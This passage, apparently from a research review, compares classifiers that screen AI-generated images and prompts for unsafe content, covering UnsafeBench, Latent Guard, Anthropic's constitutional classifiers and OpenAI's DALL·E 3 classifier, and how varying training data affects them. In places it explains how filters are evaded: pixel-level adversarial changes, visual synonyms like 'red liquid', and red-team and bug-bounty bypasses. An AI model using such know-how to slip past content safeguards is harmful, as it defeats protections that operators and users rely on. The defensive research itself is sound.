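| Stable Diffusion filter | Not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | Web | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Web | 0.650 | 0.596 |
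| MultiHeaded | Generated | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| InstructBLIP | None specific to this task | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | None specific to this task | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| LLaVA | None specific to this task | 0.674 | 0.866 |

The two classifiers known to have been trained on web images scored 5 and 11 points lower on generated images than on web ones. MultiHeaded, which was trained on 800 generated images, scored 12 points higher on generated images. This is the best evidence in the study that the match between training and test images matters, because if generated images were just harder to classify, MultiHeaded should have lost accuracy too.

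LLaVA gained 19 points on generated images without any safety training on them, so the two sets must differ in other ways, such as how blatant the sexual content is. Q16, which learned from real photographs, shows the same problem across categories. Its F1 on generated images was 31 points lower for hate and 8 points lower for violence, but 21 points higher for shocking content.

F1 also depends on how common violations are. In UnsafeBench, 36 percent of the web images and 44 percent of the generated ones are unsafe. A checker with a recall of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent on both would have an F1 of 0.81 on the web images and 0.83 on the generated ones. That difference is small compared with most in the table, but the share of unsafe images could differ more within a single category.

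Across all 11 categories, GPT-4V had the highest F1, and its score was nearly the same on web images (0.712) and generated ones (0.707). InstructBLIP and LLaVA did better on generated images overall. An unfamiliar image source therefore mainly reduced the accuracy of conventional classifiers, although GPT-4V still did worse on generated images in some categories, including hate.

### Quality, style and layout

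The generated images in UnsafeBench had a lower signal-to-noise ratio and higher entropy than the web images, which means they tended to be noisier and more complex. Qu and colleagues found two other differences when they grouped the checkers' mistakes by similarity. Many of the missed images showed nudity or violence in an artistic style, and many were grids of four or nine smaller pictures, a common way for image generators to present their results.

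To test whether style and layout were causing the mistakes, the researchers altered web images that the conventional checkers had classified correctly. They made versions that looked increasingly like oil paintings and versions that repeated the picture in a grid, then discarded any whose content had changed. Accuracy generally fell as the painting effect grew stronger and the grids got larger. This is good evidence that style and layout can cause misses, but only 17 original pictures remained, too few to estimate how many misses they cause in practice.

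Qu and colleagues also measured robust accuracy, the share of correctly classified images that a checker still classifies correctly after very slight changes to the pixels. They averaged the results from four methods, one that adds random noise and three that calculate changes to mislead a particular checker.

| Checkers | Web images | Generated images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five conventional classifiers | 0.299–0.507 | 0.290–0.444 |
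| LLaVA and InstructBLIP | 0.563–0.725 | 0.634–0.666 |

All five conventional classifiers were less robust on generated images, by up to 10 points. Among the vision-language models, LLaVA's score fell from 0.725 to 0.666, while InstructBLIP's rose from 0.563 to 0.634. GPT-4V is not included because the calculations require access to a model's internals.

The averages make the conventional classifiers look more robust to deliberate changes than they were, because random noise hardly affected any of them and accounts for a quarter of each average. Without the noise results, NudeNet's robust accuracy on web images falls from 0.299 to about 0.07. But ordinary users never produce such changes by accident, so robust accuracy describes a worst case. The F1 scores better reflect performance on images that are merely unfamiliar.

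### How much do the labels limit these results?

People often disagree about which images are unsafe, and this limits how well a checker can score. The three annotators of UnsafeBench had an agreement score (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the checkers' apparent errors are therefore probably images that other annotators would have labelled differently. This affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between web and generated images, because the annotators agreed about equally well on both (0.49 for web images and 0.46 for generated ones).

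Other datasets have worse problems. When Jin and colleagues relabelled I2P, a widely used collection of supposedly inappropriate prompts, they classified 36 percent as safe or irrelevant and another 35 percent as copyright cases, a category the original labels didn't include. A filter that correctly passed the safe prompts would have appeared to miss violations. In Adversarial Nibbler, volunteers reported stereotypes or bias in 407 pictures, but a majority of raters chose that label for only three.

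Accuracy on rare categories is also uncertain because there are few test images. Of the 12 images in Adversarial Nibbler that at least two raters labelled as hateful, ten counted as unsafe overall. The image classifiers caught three of those ten, so one different verdict would have changed their recall by ten percentage points. UnsafeBench is much larger, but its unsafe images are split among 11 categories and two sources, an average of 184 per group.

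A low F1 can also come from missing unsafe images or from wrongly flagging safe ones. On the hateful images in UnsafeBench, GPT-4V had a lower F1 than Q16 (0.423 compared with 0.533), even though it missed only 14 percent of them and Q16 missed 31 percent. GPT-4V scored lower because it wrongly flagged 43 percent of the safe images, compared with 17 percent for Q16. Without results at the same false positive rate, it isn't clear which was better at recognising hate.

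### What a mixed training set gained

Qu and colleagues trained three versions of their own checker, PerspectiveVision, on 80 percent of their UnsafeBench dataset, so all three learned from both web and generated images. For two versions, they kept CLIP and trained a small addition to it, either a scoring network or a set of adjustable text prompts. For the third, they fine-tuned LLaVA, which means they continued training the existing model on the new examples.

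The researchers tested all three on the remaining 20 percent and on five outside datasets. Three of these datasets appear to contain only unsafe images. A checker that flagged every picture would get a perfect F1 on them, so high scores there don't measure false alarms. The table shows results for the other two, SMID (photographs with moral ratings) and the generated images used to train MultiHeaded.

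| Checker | UnsafeBench test images | SMID | MultiHeaded's images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP with scoring network | 0.859 | 0.365 | 0.654 |
| CLIP with adjustable prompts | 0.687 | 0.623 | 0.500 |
| Fine-tuned LLaVA | 0.844 | 0.557 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4V, not trained on UnsafeBench | 0.717 | 0.532 | 0.577 |

The version that did best on the ordinary test was the worst on SMID. A developer who had only the random 20 percent to test on would have chosen it.

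Fine-tuned LLaVA was the best choice overall. It beat GPT-4V by 13 points on UnsafeBench and by 10 points on the outside set of generated images, but its average over all five outside datasets was only slightly higher (0.836 against 0.830, by the researchers' calculation). Its robust accuracy was 0.952 on the UnsafeBench test images and 0.912 on MultiHeaded's images, much better than the original LLaVA's.

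Qu and colleagues credit the generated images in the training data for much of this improvement. That is plausible, but they didn't train a version on web images alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from mixing sources and how much came from training on about 8,100 labelled examples of any kind. The mixture also didn't eliminate the loss of accuracy, since even on other generated images, fine-tuned LLaVA's F1 was 17 points lower than on the UnsafeBench test images. Differences in how the two datasets define unsafe content probably account for some of that gap.

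### Has the gap narrowed with newer generators and checkers?

For large vision-language models, the gap between web and generated images has probably become small. Jin and colleagues tested image checkers on about 11,400 pictures from ten generators. GPT-4o caught 86 percent of the harmful pictures and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the harmless ones. Among the conventional classifiers, Q16 caught 41 percent and wrongly flagged 6 percent, while MultiHeaded caught 54 percent and wrongly flagged 4 percent. LLaVAGuard, a vision-language model trained specifically for safety, caught only 45 percent, so the age of the conventional classifiers alone doesn't explain the difference.

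In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a checker on web images and tested it on a new set of 2,863 pictures, more than three quarters of which were generated by FLUX.1-dev, Janus Pro and Stable Diffusion 2.1. It chose the right category for 91.3 percent of them, close to its 92.0 percent on web images like its training data. This suggests a checker can handle generated pictures without losing much accuracy. But on UnsafeBench, whose images and categories came from another team, its accuracy was 71.4 percent.

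LLaVAGuard had the same weakness to a greater degree. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it was 69 percent accurate on the dataset made for it and zero percent accurate on two outside datasets, one of weapons and one of self-harm. The researchers attribute this to categories missing from its training. A checker may therefore work on images from a new generator but still fail on a dataset that categorizes harm differently.

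Older checkers remain weak on recent images. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three of them with human labels on 400 generated pictures. Stable Diffusion's filter matched the human labels on 59.0 percent of the images, MultiHeaded on 73.5 percent, and a service listed as Moderation API, apparently OpenAI's, on 89.2 percent. But Jin and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation model caught only 4 percent of the harmful pictures in their test, with an AUC of 0.504, hardly better than guessing.

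The two results are hard to reconcile. Agreement counts correct verdicts on safe images as well as unsafe ones, and the two tests probably included different kinds of harm. Several of the model's categories don't apply to images, which would lower its recall on a broad test. But an AUC so close to 0.5 is still surprising for a model that recognises any harmful images, and a problem in how the test obtained or used its scores may partly explain it. Neither figure is a reliable measure of the model's general accuracy.

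More recent specialised checkers haven't clearly done better on UnsafeBench either. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models not built around that dataset, including Llama Guard 4, ShieldGemma 2 and the paper's own checker. Their F1 scores ranged from 7.1 to 64.1 out of 100, below the 71.7 that GPT-4V reached on the UnsafeBench test images in 2024. The comparison is rough because the models may have been given different instructions.

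Song and colleagues also tested image checkers on unfamiliar policies rather than unfamiliar images. Each checker receives an image and a written policy. The same image may be acceptable under one policy and prohibited under another, as when a medical site allows nudity that a family site would block. Their larger model's F1 was 86.8 on the policies it was trained on and 67.0 on 12 others. A smaller version's F1 fell from 85.6 to 47.8.

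People scored slightly higher on the unfamiliar policies (F1 of 91.1) than on the familiar ones (89.1), so the new rules were not harder to apply in general. Large general-purpose models had mixed results. GPT-5.4 scored 57.8 on both groups, while Gemini 3 Flash rose from 67.0 on the familiar policies to 74.2 on the unfamiliar ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 52.5 to 27.0. These models had no special training on either group, and none came close to the human score on the unfamiliar policies. The test covers single models, so it can't show how well a layered system such as OpenAI's would do. It does show that a checker can lose 20 points or more when only the rule changes.

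## How are training prompts broadened, and does it help on unseen ones?

Developers get new training prompts from five main sources: the service's own traffic, a language model, rewritten versions of prompts they already have, testers who try to get past the filter, and harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. Each source has blind spots that depend on who or what picks the prompts.

### Real prompts, chosen by the current filter

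Traffic from a live service contains the slang, mistakes and half-finished sentences of real prompts. But violations are so rare in it that labelling a random sample wastes most of the annotators' time. Active learning reduces this waste by using the current classifier to select which prompts people label.

In the procedure Markov and colleagues described in 2022, OpenAI's latest classifier first scored a large random sample of traffic. The team then drew some prompts from the sample at random, so that part of the labelled data still resembled ordinary use. It drew others because they scored above a threshold in some category, which made them likely violations, and the rest because they scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Finally, the team adjusted the mix so that large groups of similar prompts didn't crowd out small ones. It weighted each group by the square root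 of its size, so a group of 10,000 counted ten times as much as a group of 100, instead of a hundred times.

About 40 percent of the prompts chosen this way broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4 percent of randomly chosen ones. The share involving self-harm rose from 0.09 to 1.85 percent, so an annotator would read about 54 prompts instead of about 1,100 to find one self-harm case.

The team also tested whether training on these prompts improved the classifier. It started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds, each time choosing about 2,000 prompts from 500,000 and retraining. In every category, the classifier improved more with active learning than with random selection.

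The weakness of active learning is that the classifier's scores don't reveal its confident mistakes. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 belongs to a type of violation that the classifier scores as almost certainly harmless. A pool of 500,000 prompts would contain about five of them, and only the random draw could pick them up. Drawing 1,000 prompts at random gives about a 1 percent chance of finding even one in a given round. Methods that select for variety might do better, but Markov and colleagues didn't test them because of the computation required.

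### Prompts written by a language model

A language model can write examples of violations that rarely appear in traffic. For self-harm, Markov and colleagues gave GPT-3 a template with blanks for details such as the narrator, the type of text and the standard of writing, and filled the blanks at random for variety. The template could also include an instruction to avoid the most obvious term for the subject, which makes it harder for a classifier to rely on it. For categories that were still rare after several rounds of active learning, the team showed the model real violations and asked for more like them.

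The table shows how much the classifier's AUPRC on real traffic improved as the team added data to about 90,000 public examples. The last row is the unweighted average across all eight categories.

| Category | Public examples only | With 69,000 synthetic examples added | With 60,000 real examples added as well |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
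| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Average of eight categories | 0.385 | 0.458 | 0.713 |

The synthetic examples helped in most categories, but the real ones helped far more. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team had designed the synthetic examples largely to correct the classifier's bias about particular groups of people, while the real examples came from the same traffic as the test. Still, it shows that a large synthetic set can be very different from what users write.

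Unlabelled traffic can also be more useful than labelled synthetic text. When the team used its technique for making public and user text look alike to the classifier, the average was 0.532 with public examples alone, and adding synthetic examples barely changed it (0.533).

Adding more synthetic text can make a classifier worse. In another experiment, the team generated twice as many examples as it had labelled ones and labelled each according to the instruction given to GPT-3, so any response to a request for a violation counted as a violation. The classifier performed worse after training on these examples. The team suspected that wrong labels were interfering with its training, since it already had plenty of good data.

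### Latent Guard and its list of concepts

Markov and colleagues' examples were for text in general. In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) built a synthetic dataset for image prompts and tested on concepts they had kept out of training.

The CoPro dataset began with 723 harmful concepts, which the language model Mixtral 8x7B generated from a few examples per category. The model then wrote image captions of at most 20 words, each containing one of the concepts, and rewrote every caption as a harmless one. In principle, the harmless version of a violent scene keeps the person and the setting but replaces the violent act with a friendly one.

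For testing, CoPro adds two more versions of each unsafe caption, one that replaces the concept with a synonym and one that replaces it with adversarial wording. This gives four versions of 56,526 captions, or 226,104 prompts. The filter was trained on captions for 578 of the concepts, with the other 145 held out.

#### How the filter compares a prompt with the list

Latent Guard learns to detect whether a prompt contains a given concept, rather than whether the prompt is unsafe, as an ordinary classifier does. It then checks the prompt against every concept on a list. It trains one small layer on top of the image generator's own text encoder, which stays frozen.

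For each concept, this layer gives more weight to the words in the prompt that relate to it, using a mechanism called cross-attention. The output is a separate summary of the prompt for every concept. If h(c) is the list of numbers that represents concept c, and h(p, c) is the summary of prompt p for that concept, the filter blocks the prompt when:

the smallest value of D(h(c), h(p, c)), over all concepts c on the list, is less than γ

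D is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. The threshold γ sets how close a match has to be.

Training moves each concept closer to the unsafe caption written for it. It also moves the concept away from harmless captions, including the harmless version of that same caption, and from unsafe captions about other concepts. The filter checks a prompt against 578 concepts in about a millisecond.

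#### Results on trained and unseen concepts

Half of the prompts in each test were unsafe, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The word list blocks any prompt that contains a listed concept. The 7-billion-parameter language model received instructions but no training on CoPro.

| | Trained concepts: named | Synonym | Adversarial | Unseen concepts: named | Synonym | Adversarial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
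| Word list, accuracy | 0.805 | 0.549 | 0.587 | 0.895 | 0.482 | 0.494 |
| Language model, accuracy | 0.747 | 0.764 | 0.867 | 0.746 | 0.757 | 0.862 |
| Latent Guard, accuracy | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.829 | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.819 |
| Latent Guard, AUC | 0.985 | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.944 | 0.913 | 0.915 |

The word list did well when the prompt named the concept but was close to guessing otherwise. Latent Guard lost much less accuracy on synonyms, even though it had trained only on captions that named the concept. When the concept was named, Latent Guard's AUC was 0.041 lower for unseen concepts than for trained ones, which means it misranked 5.6 percent of safe-unsafe prompt pairs instead of 1.5 percent. The language model did about equally well on both sets of concepts, so the unseen ones probably weren't inherently harder.

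The synonyms in CoPro are words with a similar harmful meaning. They don't include visual synonyms such as "red liquid", so an AUC of 0.913 doesn't show that the filter would catch those.

Liu and colleagues also retrained the filter with fewer concepts, and once with all the concepts but no harmless captions. These are the AUCs on unseen concepts.

| Training data | Named | Synonym | Adversarial |
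|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 578 concepts | 0.944 | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| 300 concepts | 0.921 | 0.888 | 0.927 |
| 150 concepts | 0.898 | 0.861 | 0.911 |
| 75 concepts | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.882 |
| 578 concepts, no harmless captions | 0.813 | 0.611 | 0.617 |

This is some of the most direct evidence that broader training prompts help on unseen ones. Each doubling of the number of concepts raised the AUC on named unseen concepts by roughly 0.02, and the gains hadn't levelled off by 578 concepts. However, fewer concepts presumably also meant fewer captions, so some of the benefit may have come from the amount of data rather than its variety. The filter reached an AUC of 0.884 with only 75 concepts, so most of its ability didn't depend on the other 503.

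#### What happens when a concept is missing from the list?

The operator can add a concept to Latent Guard's list at any time without retraining, for instance when an election makes a new politician a target for fake images. But the tests on unseen concepts relied on this feature. The researchers put all 145 unseen concepts on the list, so the filter had their names even though it had never been trained on them.

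Accuracy on named unseen concepts fell from 0.867 with the full list to 0.809 with half of it and 0.620 with a tenth. On trained concepts, accuracy was still 0.810 with a tenth of the list. The filter seems to have learned during training how the familiar concepts relate to each other, so a few of them could stand in for the rest. This worked much less well for unfamiliar concepts. A harm missing from both the training data and the list will often get past the filter.

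The filter was also less accurate on prompts from outside CoPro. Its AUC was 0.873 on Unsafe Diffusion, an existing collection of safe and unsafe prompts, and 0.749 on I2P++, which combines the unsafe prompts of I2P with harmless photo captions.

On I2P++, the CLIPScore baseline, which compares prompts with concepts using CLIP without further training, had an AUC of 0.299, worse than guessing. A similar baseline built on the language encoder BERT reached 0.697 and is a better baseline for judging Latent Guard's improvement. I2P's unreliable labels may also have lowered the scores.

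Latent Guard had an accuracy of 0.794 on Unsafe Diffusion and 0.701 on I2P++, compared with 0.737 and 0.654 for a conventional safe-or-unsafe classifier trained on the same CoPro captions. The list of concepts therefore added about five points. The rest of its accuracy came from the training data and the encoder, which any prompt filter could use.

CoPro's labels also have a weakness, because they describe the text and not the picture. Two image checkers flagged only 23 percent of the images that Stable Diffusion generated from unsafe test captions naming a trained concept. The checkers certainly missed some unsafe images, and Liu and colleagues warned that the checkers might be less accurate on generated images. But many captions that mention a harmful concept probably produce an acceptable picture, and a filter trained on CoPro still learns to block those captions.

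### Paraphrases and translations

Developers can also create new training prompts by translating, rewording or misspelling existing ones. This is the most direct way to address a known harm in new wording. Markov and colleagues planned to use it to reduce their classifier's weakness on typos, and thought other languages would need more non-English data. The best evidence on how well it works comes from chatbot filters.

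*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a comparison from text models. It describes filters designed to stop Anthropic's Claude models from helping people make weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what is forbidden and what is allowed. A language model then wrote requests and answers to match the rules, and further steps translated, paraphrased and otherwise disguised them. The system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. It blocked 95 percent of attempts that used disguises kept out of training, while the same chatbot without the classifiers blocked 14 percent. It also refused an extra 0.38 percent of real traffic. Performance improved with more training data and generally with more types of rewriting. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) kept the synthetic training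 data but replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request. Testers then found 0.009 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, down from 0.019. A later version, which also uses the chatbot's internal signals, flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic.

The 95 percent figure is good evidence that training on many disguises helps with new ones. But all the test attempts were versions of ten questions about chemical weapons, a subject the rules already covered, so they tested new wording rather than new harms. The successor did better in the testers' results because it processed more of the exchange. Broader training wasn't the cause, since the researchers used their standard request classifier without any special training for its new job.

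Writing the rules first and generating prompts from them should be easy to adapt to image generators. Judging the request and the result together should also be easy to adapt, as OpenAI's 2026 monitors do with prompts and pictures.

Rewriting prompts is riskier for images than for text because a paraphrase can preserve a prompt's meaning while changing the picture, or vice versa. Sharma and colleagues checked their rewritten test prompts by comparing the chatbot's answers with its answers to the originals, and discarded prompts whose answers differed too much. A similar check for images would compare the pictures generated from both prompts, which takes more computation. Without this check, a label copied from the original prompt may be wrong for the rewritten one.

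Ordinary paraphrases also miss visual synonyms. A language model that rewords a prompt about blood will normally use other words for blood, unless someone specifically asks it to describe how blood looks.

### What testers find

Red teams are testers who look for a system's failures, and developers can use what they find in further training. The public competition behind Adversarial Nibbler collected prompts that expose such failures on a large scale. At OpenAI, Markov and colleagues ran internal tests before each release. When testers found that the classifier was reacting to an irrelevant symbol or to the name of a group, the team wrote synthetic examples to correct the error and rebalanced the training data.

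Testers can find the confident mistakes that active learning misses, because they don't need the classifier's score to decide where to look. But they cover only what they think of trying, and Markov and colleagues said their manual process would not scale. The prompts also come from attempts to beat one version of a filter, so they may be less useful for the next version.

For some filters, training on adversarial examples adds little. *AEIOU* (2024) describes an image-prompt filter with one version trained only on harmless prompts and ordinary unsafe ones. That version was almost as accurate on adversarial prompts as the version trained on them. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of unsafe prompt look different to people but have similar meanings, which the filter can detect. If they are right, a good representation of meaning can partly replace extra examples, at least for the types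 of adversarial prompt in that test.

Automated testing is cheaper but can produce bad training data. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write new attempts to get past their filters. These examples improved the prototype, but the team left them out of the later system because many of the supposedly harmless ones were too similar to forbidden requests.

More training data isn't always the right response to a weakness that testers find. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find faults, turned up one method that worked against Anthropic's first system across many questions. Cunningham and colleagues studied that system's weaknesses and found that some answers looked harmless unless the classifier could also see the request. Adding more answers to the training set would not have let the classifier see the request.

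### Harmless prompts close to the boundary

Harmless prompts can help a filter catch more violations. In Latent Guard, removing the harmless captions from the training data hurt performance more than removing 503 of the 578 concepts. The AUC on synonyms of unseen concepts fell from 0.913 to 0.611, while the AUC on the concepts themselves fell only to 0.813. Without harmless captions about similar scenes, the filter probably learned less about what made the unsafe ones unsafe and relied more on the exact word. The experiment removed every harmless caption, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from how closely they resembled the unsafe ones.

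Sharma and colleagues found a similar effect with text. They trained filters with and without harmless examples written from the rules about allowed content, keeping a general pool of harmless examples in both cases. Including the examples written from the rules improved the filters' ability to stop harmful attempts by more than 40 percent. This is likely because developers set the threshold to keep false alarms below a fixed rate. If the filter can recognise a school chemistry question as harmless, developers can lower the threshold and catch more violations without blocking such questions.

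Examples away from the boundary were also useful. The rules covered harmless chemistry, harmless subjects unrelated to chemistry, and harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, which this filter was supposed to ignore. Leaving out any of the three made the filters worse.

Developers tend to leave out grim prompts that the policy allows. The instruction for writing CoPro's harmless captions asked for very positive sentences with nothing negative in them. A filter trained on such pairs could learn to treat cheerful prompts as safe and gloomy ones as unsafe. The First World War field hospital prompt would be a difficult case for it. Starting from real images, as InGuard does, is one way to find harmless prompts that a language model wouldn't produce on its own.

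### Which gains reach new kinds of prompt?

A filter can do well on unseen prompts because it has learned something general or because those prompts resemble its training data. The table compares results on familiar and unseen prompts for Latent Guard and two more recent systems.

| System | What was new in the unseen test | Familiar | Unseen |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Latent Guard, named concepts | Concepts | AUC 0.985 | AUC 0.944 |
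| SafeGuider, sexual content | Prompt collections | Recall 98.0–98.9% | Recall 94.5–99.99% |
| SafeGuider, other harms | Prompt collections | Recall 98.7% | Recall 98.6–99.99% |
| Safe codebook | Closely related subjects | Harm score down 0.14 | Harm score down 0.10–0.14 |

The results of *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) look the best. *SafeGuider* trained a small network on the text encoder's summary of each prompt, using about 80 percent of a set of 9,275 harmless photo captions and 10,585 unsafe prompts from two collections. The filter wrongly flagged 0.70 percent of harmless captions from the source used in training and 0.15 percent from a new one. On this evidence, unfamiliar collections hardly reduced its accuracy.

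There is good reason to doubt that the filter would do as well in use. Each collection was entirely harmless or entirely unsafe, and all the harmless prompts were photo captions. A filter could score well by distinguishing photo captions from the text people write for image generators, much as Fomin's classifiers could use a prompt's source to guess its label. Qi and colleagues note that some of their harmless captions contain sensitive terms, which makes the test harder for a filter that only looks for words, but the difference in style remains.

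The results on I2P add to this doubt. SafeGuider flagged 94.5 percent of I2P's sexual prompts and 98.6 percent of the others. But if Jin and colleagues were even roughly right that 36 percent of I2P is safe or irrelevant, many of the prompts SafeGuider blocked must have been harmless, and its test counted them as successes. Latent Guard couldn't have learned the same shortcut from CoPro, because one language model wrote both the safe and the unsafe captions. Latent Guard's AUC on I2P++ was only 0.749, and I suspect that figure is closer to how a small prompt filter performs on an unfamiliar collection.

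*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026), in the last row of the table, changes the image generator instead of adding a filter. It modifies the codebook, the set of visual building blocks from which the generator assembles a picture. The researchers built a safer codebook from prompts about violence, and the harm score for violence fell from 0.47 to 0.33. Scores for blood, weapons, brutality and cruelty, which they treated as unseen subjects, fell by 0.10 to 0.14. The benefit extended only to subjects that overlap heavily with violence, and the scores remained well above zero.

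The evidence that broader training data helps is strongest for new wordings of harms the data already covers. Latent Guard detected synonyms it hadn't trained on, and Anthropic's classifiers blocked new disguises of familiar questions. Real traffic and translations mostly add more examples of known kinds of prompt, which is still useful because much of what users send will be of those kinds.

The gains also extend to new concepts that are close to familiar ones or that someone has listed. Adding more concepts and harmless counterparts seems to help more with this than adding more captions about the same concepts, although no experiment here completely separates the two. For a harm that nobody has named, these methods can at most provide a first example, from the random part of a traffic sample or from an inventive tester.

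## How are training images broadened, and what has it gained?

To broaden an image classifier's training data, developers need more varied images and a label for each one. The label depends on what the generator drew, which the prompt doesn't fully determine. OpenAI learned this in 2023 while building DALL·E 3's classifier for sexual imagery.

### Labels copied from prompts

OpenAI needed a large set of labelled pictures to train the checker, and first tried to label them automatically. It used its text moderation service to classify users' prompts as safe or unsafe, then gave each picture its prompt's label. OpenAI found that these labels were too often wrong, because a prompt flagged as unsafe could still produce a safe picture. Many of Latent Guard's unsafe captions probably did the same.

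The opposite mistake is arguably worse. If a prompt for "red liquid" passes the text filter, the resulting picture is labelled safe even when it looks like a pool of blood. A checker trained on such labels learns to pass pictures whose prompts got past the text filter, even though catching the unsafe ones is the main reason to have a second check.

Wrong labels do less harm when they are random. Suppose annotators mislabel a share a of harmless pictures and a share b of violating ones, regardless of what the pictures show. If a picture has a true chance p of violating the policy, its chance of being labelled as a violation is:

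a + (1 − a − b) × p

If a is 30 percent and b is 10 percent, a clearly harmless picture has a 30 percent chance of being labeled violating, and a clearly violating one has a 90 percent chance. These errors narrow the range of scores but don't change their order as long as a and b add up to less than 1, so a classifier with enough data can still learn to rank pictures correctly. But labels copied from a prompt filter are wrong about the same kinds of picture every time, so collecting more pictures in the same way repeats the mistakes.

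### How OpenAI repaired the data

Checking every picture by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI ran them through a second classifier, a Microsoft image-scoring service that gave each picture a confidence score and a yes-or-no result. The yes-or-no results weren't reliable enough for this purpose, so OpenAI chose its own threshold. It ranked the pictures under each label by score, had people check an evenly spaced sample of 1,024, and used their judgements to decide at what score to change a label across the much larger collection. OpenAI then added more data cleaned in the same way.

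OpenAI next addressed pictures in which only a small area broke the policy. The CLIP encoder condenses a whole picture into one list of numbers, so a small area may have little effect on the score. OpenAI started with 100,000 violating and 100,000 harmless pictures, chosen because an earlier version of the classifier had scored them very high or very low. It then filled a random region covering a fifth of each harmless picture with a violating picture.

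If every composed picture had been a violation, the classifier could have learned to detect the pasting. OpenAI therefore paired each one with a harmless version, which has another harmless picture pasted into the same region. The two differ only in what the pasted region shows, so the classifier can't tell them apart by detecting the paste. Latent Guard's harmless captions serve a similar purpose for text.

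OpenAI's last change was to have the classifier score three overlapping squares from each picture and keep the highest score. It had previously scored only a square from the centre, which covers half of a picture that is twice as wide as it is tall.

### What each step gained

OpenAI measured AUC on four test sets, listed under their names from the system card. The alpha set presumably comes from the early trial of DALL·E 3 with a small group of users. Each row includes all the changes from the rows above it.

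| Step | eval1 | human | redteam2 | alpha |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline, labels mostly from prompts | 0.889 | 0.841 | 0.984 | 0.637 |
| Better training settings | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.993 | 0.739 |
| Labels cleaned | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.811 |
| More cleaned data | 0.957 | 0.939 | 0.988 | 0.826 |
| Composed images | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.988 | 0.851 |

The baseline was nearly perfect on redteam2 but misranked 36 percent of pairs on alpha, so a team that tested only on redteam2 would have found almost nothing to fix. After cleaning, the AUC on the three sets other than alpha changed by at most about half a point, so almost all the measured benefit of the last two steps was on alpha.

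Better training settings, which required no new data, produced the largest gain on alpha, 10.2 points. Cleaning the labels added 7.2 points, more data 1.5 and the composed images 2.5. Later steps had less room for improvement, but the order is much the same when each gain is measured as a share of the remaining errors. Better settings and label cleaning each removed about 28 percent of the remaining misranked pairs, more data 8 percent and the composed images 14 percent.

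OpenAI also reported results at a fixed operating point, including on hard64, a set of 64 violating images, many of which had only a small violating area.

| Step | Recall, alpha | Recall, hard64 | Recall, eval1 | False positive rate, eval1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 73.5% | 1.6% | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 83.0% | 10.9% | 87.6% | 16.9% |
| Labels cleaned | 89.8% | 37.5% | 87.4% | 9.6% |
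| More cleaned data | 92.5% | 48.4% | 88.2% | 10.6% |
| Composed images | 92.5% | 64.1% | 88.1% | 10.4% |
| Three crops | 93.9% | 78.1% | 88.1% | 10.4% |

The false positive rate on eval1 fell by more than half, while recall there hardly changed. A lower threshold alone therefore does not explain the higher recall on the hard pictures.

The baseline caught one of the 64 pictures in the hard set. Cleaning raised the total from 7 to 24, more data to 31, composed images to 41, and the three crops to 50. The crops helped much less when OpenAI applied them to the baseline, raising the total only from one picture to two, because the baseline had not learned to recognize what they showed.

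Adding more data improved AUC on alpha less than cleaning the labels or adding examples aimed at a known blind spot did. But OpenAI made the changes in only one order, and more data might have helped more if it had been added before the labels were cleaned. The system card also doesn't give the amount of data added. At the fixed operating point, however, more data raised recall on alpha by 2.7 points, while the composed images didn't raise it.

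The hard set also has only 64 pictures. The classifier caught 41 of them, so its true recall on such pictures could plausibly be anywhere from 52 to 75 percent. The baseline caught only one, which suggests that OpenAI picked these pictures because an earlier classifier had missed them. If so, almost any change to the classifier would have caught some. The composed images were also designed to address the weakness that many of the 64 share, so the result provides little evidence about other weaknesses.

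The results only partly show how many false alarms the cropping adds. Taking the highest of the three crops' scores can't lower a picture's score, so it should produce some extra false alarms, yet both rates on eval1 are the same with and without the crops. This is probably because the pictures in eval1 are square, which makes the three crops identical.

OpenAI gave no false positive rate for alpha, but the AUC of 0.851 and recall of 0.925 imply a minimum if both tables use the same pictures. The classifier scores every violating picture it flags above every harmless picture it passes, so the AUC must be at least the recall multiplied by the share of harmless pictures passed. That share can therefore be at most 92 percent, which means the classifier wrongly flagged at least 8 percent of alpha's harmless pictures.

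### Can other models supply the labels?

Using one classifier to label another's training pictures is now common, and it passes on the first classifier's mistakes. *ShieldCLIP* (2026), which retrains CLIP-style encoders to handle harmful content more safely, labels its generated pictures with two older classifiers, NudeNet for nudity and Q16 for violence and other disturbing content. A picture counts as safe only if both label it safe.

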